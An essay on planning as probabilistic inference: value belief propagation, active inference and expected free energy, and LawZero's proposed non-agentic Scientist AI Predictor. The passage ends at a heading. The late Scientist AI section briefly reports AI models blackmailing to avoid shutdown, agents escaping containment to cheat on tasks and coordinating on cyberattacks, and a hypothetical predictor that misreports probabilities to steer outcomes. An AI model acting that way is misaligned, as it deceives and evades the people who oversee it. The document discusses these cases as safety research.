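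$$\left.\begin{array}{l} F^{\text{MAP}} \\ F^{\text{marginal, equal priors}} \end{array}\right\} \le F^{\text{marginal MAP}} \le F^{\text{planning}} \le F^{\text{marginal}}$$

Among the standard types of inference, marginal MAP gives the closest lower bound on planning. For a given $q$, their entropies differ by the mutual information between state and action, which measures how much the action depends on the state. The two give the same value for the walker because going right is never worse than going left, so the walker can choose all its moves in advance without doing worse. But marginal MAP is generally intractable even on a simple chain of states, where planning inference is easy.

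How distinct planning is from other kinds of inference depends partly on what counts as inference. Toussaint and Storkey's method finds the policy with the highest expected reward, and Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues accept that it is exact. They classify it as learning because it uses expectation maximization, which changes the parameters of the factor graph, while inference usually leaves them fixed. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't undermine Toussaint and Storkey's result.

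*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) avoids the problem in another way, by treating the policy itself as the unknown and computing a posterior in which a policy's probability depends on its expected return. This is ordinary Bayesian inference and needs no optimality variables. So the case for a distinct kind of inference is strongest when the unknowns are individual states and actions in a fixed graph.

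### Value belief propagation

Belief propagation can be derived from the variational form of marginal inference. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues apply the same recipe to the planning entropy and call the result value belief propagation. For an ordinary MDP with $\lambda = 1$ and a single reward at the end, the backward messages are

$$Q_t(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, m_{t+1}(s')$$

$$m_t(s) = \max_a Q_t(s,a)$$

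starting from $m_T(s) = \exp(R(s))$. These messages are the value function on an exponential scale, and the walker's new table is an example. The forward messages give the probability of being in each state under the best policy. One pass in each direction solves the problem exactly, and the backward pass is value iteration, a classical planning algorithm.

The method is more useful when a state has many parts. A network of 20 computers, each up or down, has more than a million possible states, so a table of values soon becomes impractical. In a factored MDP, each part depends on only a few others, so the messages can stay local. But the graph now has loops, so value belief propagation has to approximate the entropy from small groups of variables. The forward messages are useful here because they indicate which states the policy is likely to reach, and therefore where the approximate values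 need to be accurate.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues also derive a linear program from a looser approximation. Every local optimum of this program is also a global optimum, and its value is never below the best achievable expected reward.

### Optimism about luck

Over-optimism is a separate problem from the walker's wasted moves. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble that pays 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 0.6 on average, so an agent that wants the highest expected reward should refuse it. With $\lambda = 1$, however, the weights are

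$$\text{sure reward: } e^1 \approx 2.72$$

$$\text{gamble: } 0.2\,e^3 + 0.8\,e^0 \approx 4.02 + 0.80 = 4.82$$

Marginal inference with equal priors picks the gamble with probability 4.82 / (4.82 + 2.72), or 0.64. Given the gamble, it assigns winning a probability of 4.02 / 4.82, or 0.83, although the real probability is still 0.2. Conditioning on success changes the estimate of the agent's luck as well as its choice of action.

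Levine points out this fault himself. One very good outcome can dominate the calculation even if much worse outcomes are likely, which leads to risk-seeking behavior.

Replacing the sum over actions with a maximum doesn't help. Planning inference at $\lambda = 1$ compares 4.82 with 2.72 and takes the gamble every time, where marginal inference takes it only 64% of the time. The reason is easier to see if we rewrite the planning objective as

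$$F_\lambda^{\text{planning}} = \max_q \Big[ \langle R \rangle_q - \frac{1}{\lambda} D(q) \Big]$$

where $D(q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the odds under $q$ and the real odds. The optimization is free to use favorable odds, at a price. For the gamble, raising the probability of winning to 0.83 brings the average reward to 2.50 and costs 0.93. That leaves 1.57, which beats the sure reward.

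Lowering $\lambda$ raises the price of changing the odds:

| $\lambda$ | Probability of winning under $q$ | Value of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.57 | Gamble |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.06 | Gamble |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.68 | Sure reward |
| Approaching 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | Sure reward |

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the penalty for any departure from the real odds becomes prohibitive, and planning inference maximizes ordinary expected reward. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that the optimization then becomes a standard linear program for MDPs.

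The same fix doesn't work for marginal inference, because $\lambda$ controls both its attitude to risk and its randomness. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the rewards are so small that the choice between actions is nearly random, and it takes the gamble 49% of the time. Levine's remedy is to require $q$ to use the real transition probabilities, which removes the optimism but leaves the randomness. The gamble then counts for its true average of 0.6, and the agent still takes it 40% of the time at a temperature of 1.

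The planning entropy stops the objective from rewarding uncertainty about actions, but it doesn't ensure that plans relying on lucky outcomes are penalized, as the gamble shows at $\lambda = 1$. A small $\lambda$ is also needed, so that the objective weighs outcomes by close to their actual probabilities. Later descriptions sometimes attribute both effects to the planning entropy. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, which extends the framework to active inference, describe it as a correction that penalizes plans dependent on lucky outcomes.

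### Plans that cannot react

Some types of inference have another defect, even when they use the real odds. Suppose the pump from the earlier examples starts out sound and the operator has three days to earn from it. If the operator must write the schedule in advance, the best one is to run the pump every day, which earns 27.68 on average. An operator who checks the pump each morning can service it if it is faulty on the second day, which raises the average to 28.28.

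Marginal MAP inference gives the first figure and planning inference gives the second, both with $\lambda$ approaching zero. The fixed schedule loses money because it can't adapt to what happens along the way, even though its estimate of the odds is correct. The gamble involves no later decisions, so adapting would not have helped there.

The difference is small for the pump but can be large in other problems. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues built a test in which the agent controls how much it needs to react to its location. It moves among six locations and has a dial with settings from 0 to 5. With the dial at 5, it can jump from any other location to the goal with certainty, but the right action depends on where it is. As the dial goes down, the agent becomes more likely to reach the goal whichever move it picks, and at 0 every move reaches the goal from any location except the goal itself.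 Changing the dial sends the agent to a random location other than the goal. Reaching the goal at the last step earns a reward of 1 if the dial is at 5 and 0.33 if it is lower.

Value belief propagation left the dial at 5, waited for the last move and jumped to the goal, earning a reward of 1. An idealized version of SOGBOFA-LC, a planner that approximates marginal MAP inference, spent its first five actions turning the dial down to 0 and earned 0.33. It recalculated at every step, so it could have reacted, but each calculation assumed a fixed sequence of future actions. It therefore gave up two thirds of the reward to create conditions in which such a sequence would work. Exact MAP inference did even worse, averaging about 0.13.

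The researchers designed this problem to expose the defect, so it shows that the loss can be large but not how often that happens. They also note that adding more states and steps would make the gap arbitrarily large.

### Results on less tailored problems

Their larger experiment used 5,000 randomly generated factored MDPs, with two possible values for each part of the state, two actions and four time steps. The only reward was for getting one part of the state into the right condition at the end. The researchers kept the problems small so they could compute exact answers for every type of inference and compare the approximations with those answers. They varied how random the results of actions were, from 0, where each action has one certain result, to 1, where all results are equally likely.

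When actions had very uncertain results, value belief propagation, though approximate, estimated the best achievable reward more accurately than any other type of inference, including exact marginal MAP, and chose better next actions. When results were nearly certain, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better. Planning inference is the right calculation in both settings, but when results are nearly certain, the standard types of inference approximate it so closely that message-passing errors matter more than the choice of type.

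Marginal inference was often better at choosing actions than at estimating rewards. If each action has one certain result and the only aim is to reach a goal, every sequence of actions with a positive posterior probability reaches it. For example, if the walker's moves always succeed, it can go left first and still reach the goal, because it has two steps remaining in which to go right. In such problems, marginal inference underestimates the best chance of success because it averages in the failures, but it never recommends a plan that fails.

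The third experiment used six domains from a 2011 international planning competition, including traffic control and managing a computer network. Each domain had ten problems of increasing difficulty, and the researchers averaged rewards over 30 simulations per problem. In the four domains that scored below 0.05 on the randomness scale, planning inference was competitive with the best existing methods but had no general advantage. In the other two, Game of Life (0.18) and SysAdmin (0.23), value belief propagation and the linear program clearly beat SOGBOFA-LC.

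These results support the mathematics fairly well, because the advantage appears where the theory predicts it. They also show that the advantage has limited practical importance. No competition domain was as random as the synthetic problems on which value belief propagation outperformed the other methods most clearly. In five of the six domains, ARollout, a method based on approximate marginal inference, was not noticeably worse than the others.

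### Whether an investigator could see the difference

Planning might still be detectable inside a network. With two steps left, the planning messages for the three squares are 0.64, 0.96 and 1, while the messages for reconstructing a random walk are 0.16, 0.48 and 1. Finding the larger numbers would be evidence against plain reconstruction of a random walk. Finding the operation that produced them would be better evidence, because planning inference alternates between summing over outcomes and taking a maximum over actions.

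However, the larger numbers could come from either a planner or a predictor of someone else's competent behavior. If a network were trained on records of a walker who always goes right, ordinary belief propagation would give that walker's chances of arriving, which are also 0.64, 0.96 and 1. In general, if a model represents the observed person as acting optimally, summing over that person's actions gives the same answer as taking the maximum.

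Taking a maximum isn't conclusive evidence of planning either. The Viterbi algorithm, a standard way to find the likeliest hidden history behind a series of readings, uses maxima throughout but doesn't choose actions. Planning inference is distinct because it treats actions differently from outcomes. To recognize this, an investigator must already know which of the network's internal variables represent actions.

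Even that distinction disappears when every action has one certain result and the starting state is known. MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference then all give the same value, because there is nothing left to sum over, and the same maximizing procedure can decode the past or plan the future. Four of the six competition domains were close to this condition.

When results are uncertain, the boundary between marginal and planning inference is continuous. Value belief propagation normally uses a smoothed version of the maximum,

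$$m_t(s) = \Big( \sum_a Q_t(s,a)^{1/\epsilon} \Big)^{\epsilon}$$

in which $\epsilon = 1$ gives the ordinary sum and $\epsilon$ near zero gives something close to the maximum. For the walker's first step, the probability of going right is 72% at $\epsilon = 1$, 77% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.1. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues typically start with $\epsilon$ at 1 and lower it to 0.01 as the calculation proceeds, because this helps the messages settle. Their planner therefore begins each problem by running ordinary belief propagation.

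The smoothing is also equivalent to adding a bonus for randomness, with weight $\alpha$, to the agent's objective, where $\epsilon = \alpha\lambda$. At $\epsilon = 1$, marginal inference is exact for this generalized form of maximum-entropy planning, even when actions have uncertain results.

That equivalence is weaker than it sounds, because at exactly $\epsilon = 1$ the policy cancels out of the objective. Every policy that gives each action some probability then scores equally well, including the marginal posterior. At values slightly below 1, one policy scores best, and it is almost identical to the marginal posterior. A system that optimizes such an objective could be indistinguishable in practice from one that runs belief propagation.

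Planning can also use ordinary sum-product updates throughout. Nuijten and colleagues put the current policy into the factor that describes how actions change the state, run sum-product message passing, and update the policy from the resulting beliefs. If each round of message passing finishes before the policy changes, the walker's policy improves exactly as it did under expectation maximization. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) treats belief propagation and planning as members of one family that differ in their factors, so an investigator who identified only the update rule would miss the difference.

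Watching what a system does may not help much in telling whether it uses ordinary inference or the kind specific to planning. In one of Nuijten and colleagues' tests, an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in unknown places. Ordinary belief propagation succeeded in 51.9% of episodes and the version with the planning correction in 54.5%, a difference within the margin of error.

The maximization can even happen outside the inference. ARollout runs a forward pass of belief propagation for each possible first action, scores the results and picks the action with the highest score. Only that last comparison looks like planning. If a network did the scoring and a few lines of ordinary code did the comparison, someone examining the network would find only belief propagation.

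The type of inference a network performs is therefore useful evidence, but mostly for planning rather than against it. Suppose an investigator starts with a 20% estimate that a network plans, and guesses that half of all planning networks, but only 5% of the others, would show a clear alternation between sums over outcomes and maxima over actions. Finding the alternation would raise the estimate to 71%, while failing to find it would lower the estimate only to 12%. The guesses could easily be wrong, but failing to find the alternation is weak evidence against planning as long as many planning networks would not show it.

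## The active inference view, in which goals are prior beliefs

Conditioning on success and maximizing reward both add a goal to a model of how the world works. In active inference, the goal is already one of the beliefs in the model. An agent that wants to be warm expects to be warm, and it acts to make that expectation come true. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the theory with Thomas Parr, Lancelot Da Costa and others to explain how living things behave, and engineers have since built planners based on it.

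### One quantity for perception and action

The theory rests on the free-energy principle, which van de Laar, Koudahl and colleagues (2022), in *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models*, state as the claim that biological agents perceive and act so as to minimize variational free energy. For evidence $e$, unknowns $h$ and a belief $q$ about those unknowns, this is

$$F[q] = \big\langle \log q(h) - \log p(h, e) \big\rangle_q = D\big(q(h)\,\|\,p(h \mid e)\big) - \log p(e)$$

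where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Minimizing $F$ is variational inference with the sign reversed. Since $D$ is never negative, $F$ can't fall below $-\log p(e)$, the "surprise" of the evidence.

Suppose the pump's sensor reads noisy on the first day. If the operator ignores the reading and keeps believing that the chance of a fault is 10%, the free energy is 1.47. Perception lowers free energy by improving the belief. Updating to the correct 31% brings it down to 1.35, which is $-\log 0.26$, the minimum for this reading. A quiet reading would have had a surprise of only 0.30, so action can lower free energy further by changing what there is to observe.

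To plan, the agent also needs a goal prior, a belief about its future observations or states that favors the ones it wants. An operator who wants a quiet pump has a goal prior that makes quiet readings very probable. Each candidate plan is then treated as a model of the future, and the agent picks the plan whose model has the most evidence. Van de Laar and colleagues leave the goal prior out of the model that the agent uses for perception. This is sensible because an operator who let the wish for quiet influence the diagnosis would underestimate the chance of a fault.

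### Expected free energy

Future observations are unknown, so active inference usually scores plans by their expected free energy. If $a$ is a plan, and $s$ and $o$ are the states and observations while the agent carries it out, then

$$G(a) = \Big\langle \log \frac{q(s)}{p(s \mid o, a)\, \hat p(o)} \Big\rangle_q = -\underbrace{\Big\langle \log \frac{p(s \mid o, a)}{q(s)} \Big\rangle_q}_{\text{epistemic value}} - \underbrace{\big\langle \log \hat p(o) \big\rangle_q}_{\text{extrinsic value}}$$

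where $\hat p(o)$ is the goal prior and $q$ is the agent's prediction under the plan. Extrinsic value is the goal-seeking part, and it is high when the plan leads to observations that the goal prior favors. Epistemic value is the information-seeking part. It measures how much the agent expects its observations to change its beliefs about hidden states.

Because both parts have the same units, the formula determines how much of one can make up for a loss in the other. After one noisy reading, an inspection that reveals the pump's true condition has an epistemic value of 0.62. An operator who minimizes $G$ would give up a preferred outcome for that inspection if the goal prior made the preferred outcome less than 1.85 times as probable as the alternative. The operator would do so even if they were going to scrap the pump that evening. Ordinary planning would assign the inspection no value in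 that case, because the operator could not use the result.

Van de Laar and colleagues also describe another way to divide the same quantity, which holds approximately:

$$G(a) \approx \underbrace{\big\langle H\big(p(o \mid s)\big) \big\rangle_q}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{D\big(q(o)\,\|\,\hat p(o)\big)}_{\text{risk}}$$

Ambiguity is the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the agent knew the state. Risk is the divergence between the observations the agent predicts and the ones it wants. Risk makes a goal prior behave differently from a reward. Suppose an agent's goal prior gives tea a probability of 70% and coffee 30%. If the reward were $\log \hat p$, the best choice would be tea every time. But always having tea has a risk of 0.36, while having tea 70% of the time and coffee 30% of the time has a risk of zero.

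### Whether information-seeking follows from inference

If expected free energy were just free energy applied to the future, an agent that did nothing but inference would automatically seek information. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2021), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, argue that it would not. For a reading that has already arrived, free energy compares the updated belief with the model. The natural extension to the future averages the same comparison over predicted readings:

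$$F_{\text{future}}(a) = \Big\langle \log \frac{q(s \mid o)}{f(s, o \mid a)} \Big\rangle_q$$

where $f$ is the model with the goals included. Expected free energy has $q(s)$, the belief before the reading, in place of $q(s \mid o)$. The difference between them is the expected information gain:

$$G(a) = F_{\text{future}}(a) - \Big\langle \log \frac{q(s \mid o)}{q(s)} \Big\rangle_q$$

So the reward for learning comes from this subtraction, because $F_{\text{future}}$ alone does not reward exploration. Millidge and colleagues put preferences into the link between states and observations, and their version of $F_{\text{future}}$ then penalizes information gain, which discourages exploration. In van de Laar and colleagues' model, information gain does not affect $F_{\text{future}}$ when beliefs are exact.

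Although they work within active inference, Van de Laar and colleagues accept that expected free energy does not have the form of a variational free energy. They also object that its definition includes the posterior $p(s \mid o, a)$, which the agent has yet to infer, so the objective depends on the procedure for minimizing it.

According to *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Tschantz and colleagues, 2020), active inference and Levine's framework differ mainly in how they encode value. Levine leaves the model of the world alone and adds an optimality variable to represent reward, while active inference puts value into the model's prior. This difference matters less when preferences concern states. A goal prior proportional to $\exp(R(s))$ is then the same factor that an optimality variable contributes, up to a constant, so it produces the same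 messages. But leaving the optimality variable unobserved restores an unbiased forecast, whereas a prior that combines forecasts with preferences has no separate variable to leave unobserved.

### Building the missing terms into the model

One reply to Millidge and colleagues is to change the model so that ordinary free energy produces the missing terms. Nuijten and colleagues proved that this is possible in an April 2025 version of their work, which has Bert de Vries as first author. They were dissatisfied with planners that search a tree of possible plans, because a hand-designed search procedure fits badly with the free-energy principle, which holds that all cognition comes from minimizing free energy. They also wanted a planner that could be interrupted at any time and still return a usable answer.

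Their solution multiplies the model by extra factors, called epistemic priors. In the 2026 version, where $\theta$ stands for unknown features of the environment such as the location of a reward, these are

$$\tilde p(a) \propto \exp\big( H[q(s \mid a)] \big)$$

$$\tilde p(s) \propto \exp\big( -\langle H[q(o \mid s, \theta)] \rangle_{q(\theta \mid s)} \big)$$

$$\tilde p(o, s) \propto \exp\big( D( q(\theta \mid o, s) \,\|\, q(\theta \mid s) ) \big)$$

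The first factor favors plans that leave many future states possible. The second favors states with predictable observations, and the third favors observations that are informative about $\theta$. With these factors included, variational free energy equals the average of $G$ over plans, plus a constant and a penalty for changing beliefs.

This shows that a planner can minimize expected free energy by variational inference, but not that information-seeking follows from inference alone. I don't expect it to satisfy a critic.

 

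In the 2026 version, Nuijten and colleagues explain that they constructed the epistemic priors to make free energy split in this way, not to represent an agent's intuitive preferences. The priors also depend on $q$, the belief that the agent is still computing. Millidge and colleagues' point therefore still holds in a weaker form, because someone has to build information-seeking into the model.

The 2026 version adds experiments that compare three objectives: marginal inference with a goal prior, marginal inference with a goal prior and Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues' planning entropy, and marginal inference with a goal prior and epistemic priors. In a T-shaped maze, a reward lies in one of two arms, and a cue off the direct route reveals which. With the epistemic priors, the agent visited the cue and found the reward in all 200 episodes. With the other two objectives, it never visited the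 cue, and it found the reward about half the time.

A second maze adapts the dial problem, in which the agent can give up some reward to avoid having to react. The maze also hides which location is the goal. The agent succeeded in every episode with the epistemic objective, in 17% with the planning objective and in none with the marginal objective. In the third test, an agent with a narrow field of view had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It succeeded in 89% of episodes with the epistemic objective, 89% with the planning objective and 4% with the marginal one. The epistemic objective did as well as the planning objective without the planning correction, although Nuijten and colleagues take the results to confirm that the correction is necessary for this task.

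### Planning and epistemic corrections

In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten and colleagues argue that planning with expected free energy needs both kinds of correction. They rewrite the epistemic priors as entropy terms and place them alongside the planning correction. In the notation used for MDPs, the additions to free energy at each step are:

| Objective | Added to the free energy |
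|---|---|
| Marginal inference | Nothing |
| Cross-entropy planning | $H(a_t \mid s_t)$ |
| Risk-minimizing planning | $H(a_t \mid s_t) - H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ |
| Planning with expected free energy | $H(a_t \mid s_t) - H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) + 2H(o_t \mid s_t, \theta) - H(o_t \mid s_t)$ |

The factor of two in the last row comes from two effects. One copy of $H(o_t \mid s_t, \theta)$ penalizes ambiguity. The other, together with $-H(o_t \mid s_t)$, rewards novelty, which is how much the agent expects to learn about $\theta$ from an observation.

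The planning correction is the term $H(a_t \mid s_t)$, and Nuijten and colleagues say that adding it makes the agent maximize expected reward. That requires an assumption they don't name. When the agent sees the state and knows the dynamics, adding the correction to the free energy leaves, at each step,

$$\big\langle D\big( q(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \,\|\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \big) \big\rangle_q - \big\langle \log p(a_t) \big\rangle_q - \big\langle \log \hat p(s_{t+1}) \big\rangle_q$$

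If $q$ has to use the model's transition probabilities, the first term is zero. If all actions are equally probable beforehand, the second is constant. The rest equals negative expected reward plus a constant when $\hat p$ is proportional to $\exp(R)$. Without the restriction on $q$, the agent still overestimates how likely favorable transitions are.

### Three grid worlds

Nuijten and colleagues tested the corrections in three small grid worlds, with 1,000 episodes for each method. Each world has an unknown layout or unknown contents and offers an action that gathers information.

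Frozen Lake is a 4-by-4 grid with two hidden holes. The agent gets noisy readings about every square, and a scan makes all later readings almost perfect. Scanning takes a step, and its prior probability is a tenth of a movement's, which adds a penalty of $\log 10$, or about 2.3. In RockSample, also 4 by 4, three rocks are each good or bad with equal probability. Sampling a good rock earns 2, sampling a bad one loses 3, and leaving the grid earns 1. The agent can check a rock from a distance, but each check gives only one reading, which is perfect at the rock and 75% accurate two squares away. Wumpus World is a 5-by-5 grid with four pits, a monster and some gold. A scan makes the warning signals more accurate for only one step, and they indicate that a pit is nearby but not where it is.

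| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief propagation | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Value belief propagation | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Risk-minimizing planning | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier method without the novelty term | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Planning with expected free energy | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The earlier method did well on Frozen Lake because a scan there permanently reduces ambiguity. In the other two environments, a scan or check is useful for what a single reading reveals about the layout or the rocks, and only the full method accounts for that. On RockSample, the full method retrieved 98.7% of the good rocks, while every other method went straight to the exit.

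These results are good evidence that the observation terms matter for planners of this kind, but weaker evidence for two broader conclusions. The first is that the planning correction is necessary. No test removes that correction alone, because the only method without it, plain belief propagation, also lacks all the other corrections. Adding the planning correction to belief propagation raised success on Wumpus World by about four percentage points and made no clear difference elsewhere.

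The second is that an agent must value information for its own sake. The policies in these tests choose actions according to the agent's state, which in RockSample is its position. They can't represent a rule such as "sample the rock if the check comes back good", so a planner that only maximizes reward gains nothing by checking. A planner that could plan to act on the reading would check in order to get more reward. An agent that knew which rocks were good could earn at most 4 on average: 1 for leaving, plus 2 for each good rock, with an average of 1.5 good rocks. The full method reached that level, but an ordinary reward-maximizing planner with a richer policy could too, and Nuijten and colleagues didn't include one in their tests.

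### What fixes a planning method

Nuijten and colleagues specify a planning method by three choices. The first is the generative model, including its dynamics and goal prior. The second is whether the agent controls each variable, infers it as a state or parameter, or observes it. The third is the entropy correction, which determines the objective. In their account, only the third choice distinguishes active inference from other planning methods.

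The name of the message-passing algorithm settles none of these. The epistemic corrections, like the planning correction, only change the factors that sum-product messages pass through. With both kinds in place, the factor for the dynamics becomes

$$\frac{P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \theta)\; r(a_t \mid s_t)}{r(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}$$

where each $r$ is a conditional probability that the algorithm recomputes from its current beliefs. In a trained network, the factors could also contain a goal.

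Roles matter because, as with the walker's first step, the same posterior can be a reconstruction of a past move or a recommendation for a future one, depending on whether anyone still controls that move.

The distinction between the first and third choices is partly a matter of description. Nuijten and colleagues prove that adding epistemic priors to the model gives exactly the same objective as keeping the model unchanged and adding the epistemic entropy terms to its objective. An investigator could therefore correctly describe the same planner as having its information-seeking in the model or in the objective.

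Approximations can also change what a planner does. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* examines agents that must learn the probabilities in their own models. A common shortcut treats beliefs about those probabilities as independent of beliefs about states and observations. This makes the novelty term exactly zero, so an agent designed to explore in order to learn its model loses the incentive to do so.

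### Thermostats and people

One objection to the theory is that it is too broad to distinguish agents from everything else. We can describe a thermostat as believing that the room will be at 20 degrees and switching on the heating to make that belief true. We can describe a person putting on a coat in the same way. If both minimize free energy, we can't determine whether a system is an agent from the fact that it minimizes free energy.

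A defender of active inference can reply that the theory distinguishes a thermostat from a person by their models. A thermostat only has to respond to the current temperature, so it doesn't need to represent the future or alternative plans. A person can compare what would happen under several plans, and can look for information before choosing one. For example, a person might check a second thermometer if the first seems unreliable, while a simple thermostat keeps responding to the one it has.

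The reply works, but it depends on how far ahead the model looks, which variables the system controls, and whether it compares plans, and the free-energy principle doesn't supply these features by itself. They are matters of degree, so the theory offers no sharp line. It also allows for systems that plan without preferring any outcome in the world. Nuijten and colleagues note that removing the risk term from expected free energy leaves Bayesian experimental design, which chooses experiments by how much they are expected to reveal. Such a system has no preferred result, but it still chooses its actions for their consequences.

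## The view that inference can be kept free of goals

LawZero wants to build an inference machine that, unlike a system that designs experiments, doesn't choose actions. Its proposed Scientist AI is built around the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor is given the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05.

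The proposal comes from a 2025 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. In July 2026, LawZero announced the formal argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by a team led by Bengio. "Disinterested" means that the Predictor has no stake in the effects of its answers.

### Predicting agents without being one

A predictor can model someone's goal without sharing it, like the program that infers where the walker is heading. LawZero's researchers think this holds however capable the predictor becomes. They argue that a posterior can include detailed models of ambitious or malicious agents without being an agent.

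Predicting differs from acting in what the outputs depend on. In LawZero's minimal sense, a system "cares" about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences influence the outputs. Suppose the owner will scrap the pump if the reported probability of a fault is above 50%. A system that computes 31% and reports 31%, whatever the owner will do, is only predicting. A system that computes 31% but reports 55% because that gets the pump scrapped is acting. Both systems could run the same message passing up to the last step.

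Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is agentic if it reliably achieves goals despite chance and opposition. The less likely random behavior is to achieve the same goals, the more agentic the system is. In his example of Go, if 1 move in 100 is good enough and a win takes about 100 such moves, random play wins with probability $0.01^{100}$, or $10^{-200}$. The laws of physics have no agency on this scale, and he wants a predictor that resembles a very good simulator of them.

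LawZero worries mainly about implicit agency, which is hidden in a model's weights. Explicit agency comes from something an engineer builds, such as a loop that keeps a model acting until a task is done, and anyone with access can inspect the loop. LawZero cites an Anthropic experiment in which models from several companies controlled a fictitious firm's email account and resorted to blackmail when threatened with shutdown. Nobody had designed them to protect themselves. But a Claude model stopped when researchers directed it to put ethical principles first, so the behavior may have depended more on the instructions than on a fixed drive.

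More recent cases are harder to attribute to an artificial setup. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and coordinated on goals that nobody had specified, including cyberattacks.

### Facts and claims

Language models first learn to continue text that people wrote for many reasons, so a model that imitates it well also imitates sales talk, threats and lies. The Scientist AI's training data would separate what is known from what people say. A direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven result would become a factual statement. Everything else would become a communication act, a record that someone said something, with details such as the source and date. For example, the data would not state that red is the best color, only that a certain person said so.

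For example, suppose a mechanic who sells repairs calls the pump faulty on 90% of the days when it is faulty and 50% of the days when it is sound. If the pump is faulty on 10% of days, he says "faulty" 54% of the time, and a model that imitated him would output "faulty" just as often. But the probability of a fault after he says so is only about 17% (0.09 / 0.54). His interest in selling repairs helps explain what he says, but there is no reason for the Predictor to adopt it as a goal.

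The design also has to make the Predictor estimate whether claims are true. Whenever a record contains someone's claim that X, a second trained model, the Explainer, must include "X is true" among the hidden variables that might explain the record. The Predictor then assigns that variable a probability. This trains the Predictor on factual questions in areas where the data contain few verified facts. Users later ask whether X is true, because asking whether someone would claim X would only reveal what a person would probably say.

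This process, called epistemic contextualization, is the least developed part of the design. LawZero's researchers specify what the finished records must look like but don't provide a working method for converting the world's text into that form. They also require the Predictor to be trained from scratch, because an existing language model has already learned from text without these labels.

### Training that ignores consequences

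The training target is the posterior given a fixed dataset $D_n$:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Here $y$ is the statement in question, $x$ is the context, and $P_0$ is a prior over causal models of the world. This prior should be broad and favor simpler models. The training objective $J$ must be zero if the Predictor matches $P_n$ on every permitted question and positive otherwise. Computing $P_n$ exactly is infeasible, so the Explainer suggests a few relevant hidden statements at a time, and the system averages over several such sets.

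Informally, consequence invariance requires that nothing in training reward, penalize or select a Predictor because of what its released answers cause. This covers the objective, the rule for updating the network, and the choice among saved versions. For example, engineers would violate this requirement if they released two versions for a month and kept the one with fewer errors, because that version might have made fewer errors by influencing events.

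The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences. It must answer interventional queries, written with do(), about what would happen if someone released a particular answer. Training scores it on how closely its forecast matches the posterior, not on whether the outcome was good. If people later record what its answers led to, they can use those records only as ordinary data in a new training run.

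The formal definition uses symmetry. Let $\Omega$ be the set of possible worlds, each of which assigns a value to every variable. Let $V_{\text{past}}$ contain the causal models, the training records and everything that could have caused those records. The Predictor's released answers always belong to the future. The allowed reshufflings of the future are

$$\mathcal{C} = \big\{ \text{invertible } \sigma : \Omega \to \Omega \;\big|\; P_0 = P_0 \circ \sigma \text{ on events},\ \forall \omega \in \Omega:\ \omega[V_{\text{past}}] = \sigma(\omega)[V_{\text{past}}] \big\}$$

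Each $\sigma$ rearranges future events without changing the past or the prior probability of any event. Write $\sigma x$ for the statement that describes the rearranged version of $x$, and $\sigma Q$ for the predictor that answers with $Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$. Consequence invariance then means, for every $\sigma$ in $\mathcal{C}$:

| What is invariant | Condition |
|---|---|
| Predictor $Q$ | $Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$ whenever both are permitted queries |
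| Objective $J$ | $J(Q) = J(\sigma Q)$ |
| Training process $\nu$ | $\nu(Q' \mid Q) = \nu(\sigma Q' \mid \sigma Q)$ |

In the last row, $\nu(Q' \mid Q)$ is the probability that one training update turns predictor $Q$ into predictor $Q'$. The design requires the objective and the training process to be invariant, but not the Predictor at every stage, since an ordinary error can break the symmetry.

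Accuracy alone doesn't keep a predictor from pursuing a goal, as one of the researchers' examples shows. A marker moves one step left or right along a number line, and whatever probability between 1/4 and 3/4 the predictor gives for a move to the right becomes the true probability. The predictor could steer the marker toward 5 by forecasting 3/4 whenever the marker is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above. Its forecasts would always be accurate.

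If the prior treats left and right alike, an invariant predictor must give probabilities for "right" at −3 and 3 that add up to 1. The steering predictor gives 3/4 at both, so it fails this test. But a predictor that steers toward 0 passes, because it gives 3/4 at −3 and 1/4 at 3. The researchers acknowledge this exception.

Consequence invariance therefore rules out only one kind of goal, which is favoring one outcome over another that the prior treats as equivalent. The researchers prove that the exact posterior always has this property, because reshuffling leaves both the prior and the data unchanged. But the proof holds for any question and any prior, including one that already favors some outcomes. It also covers the 0.72 probability of going right that comes from conditioning on the walker's success.

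### Agency in the outer code

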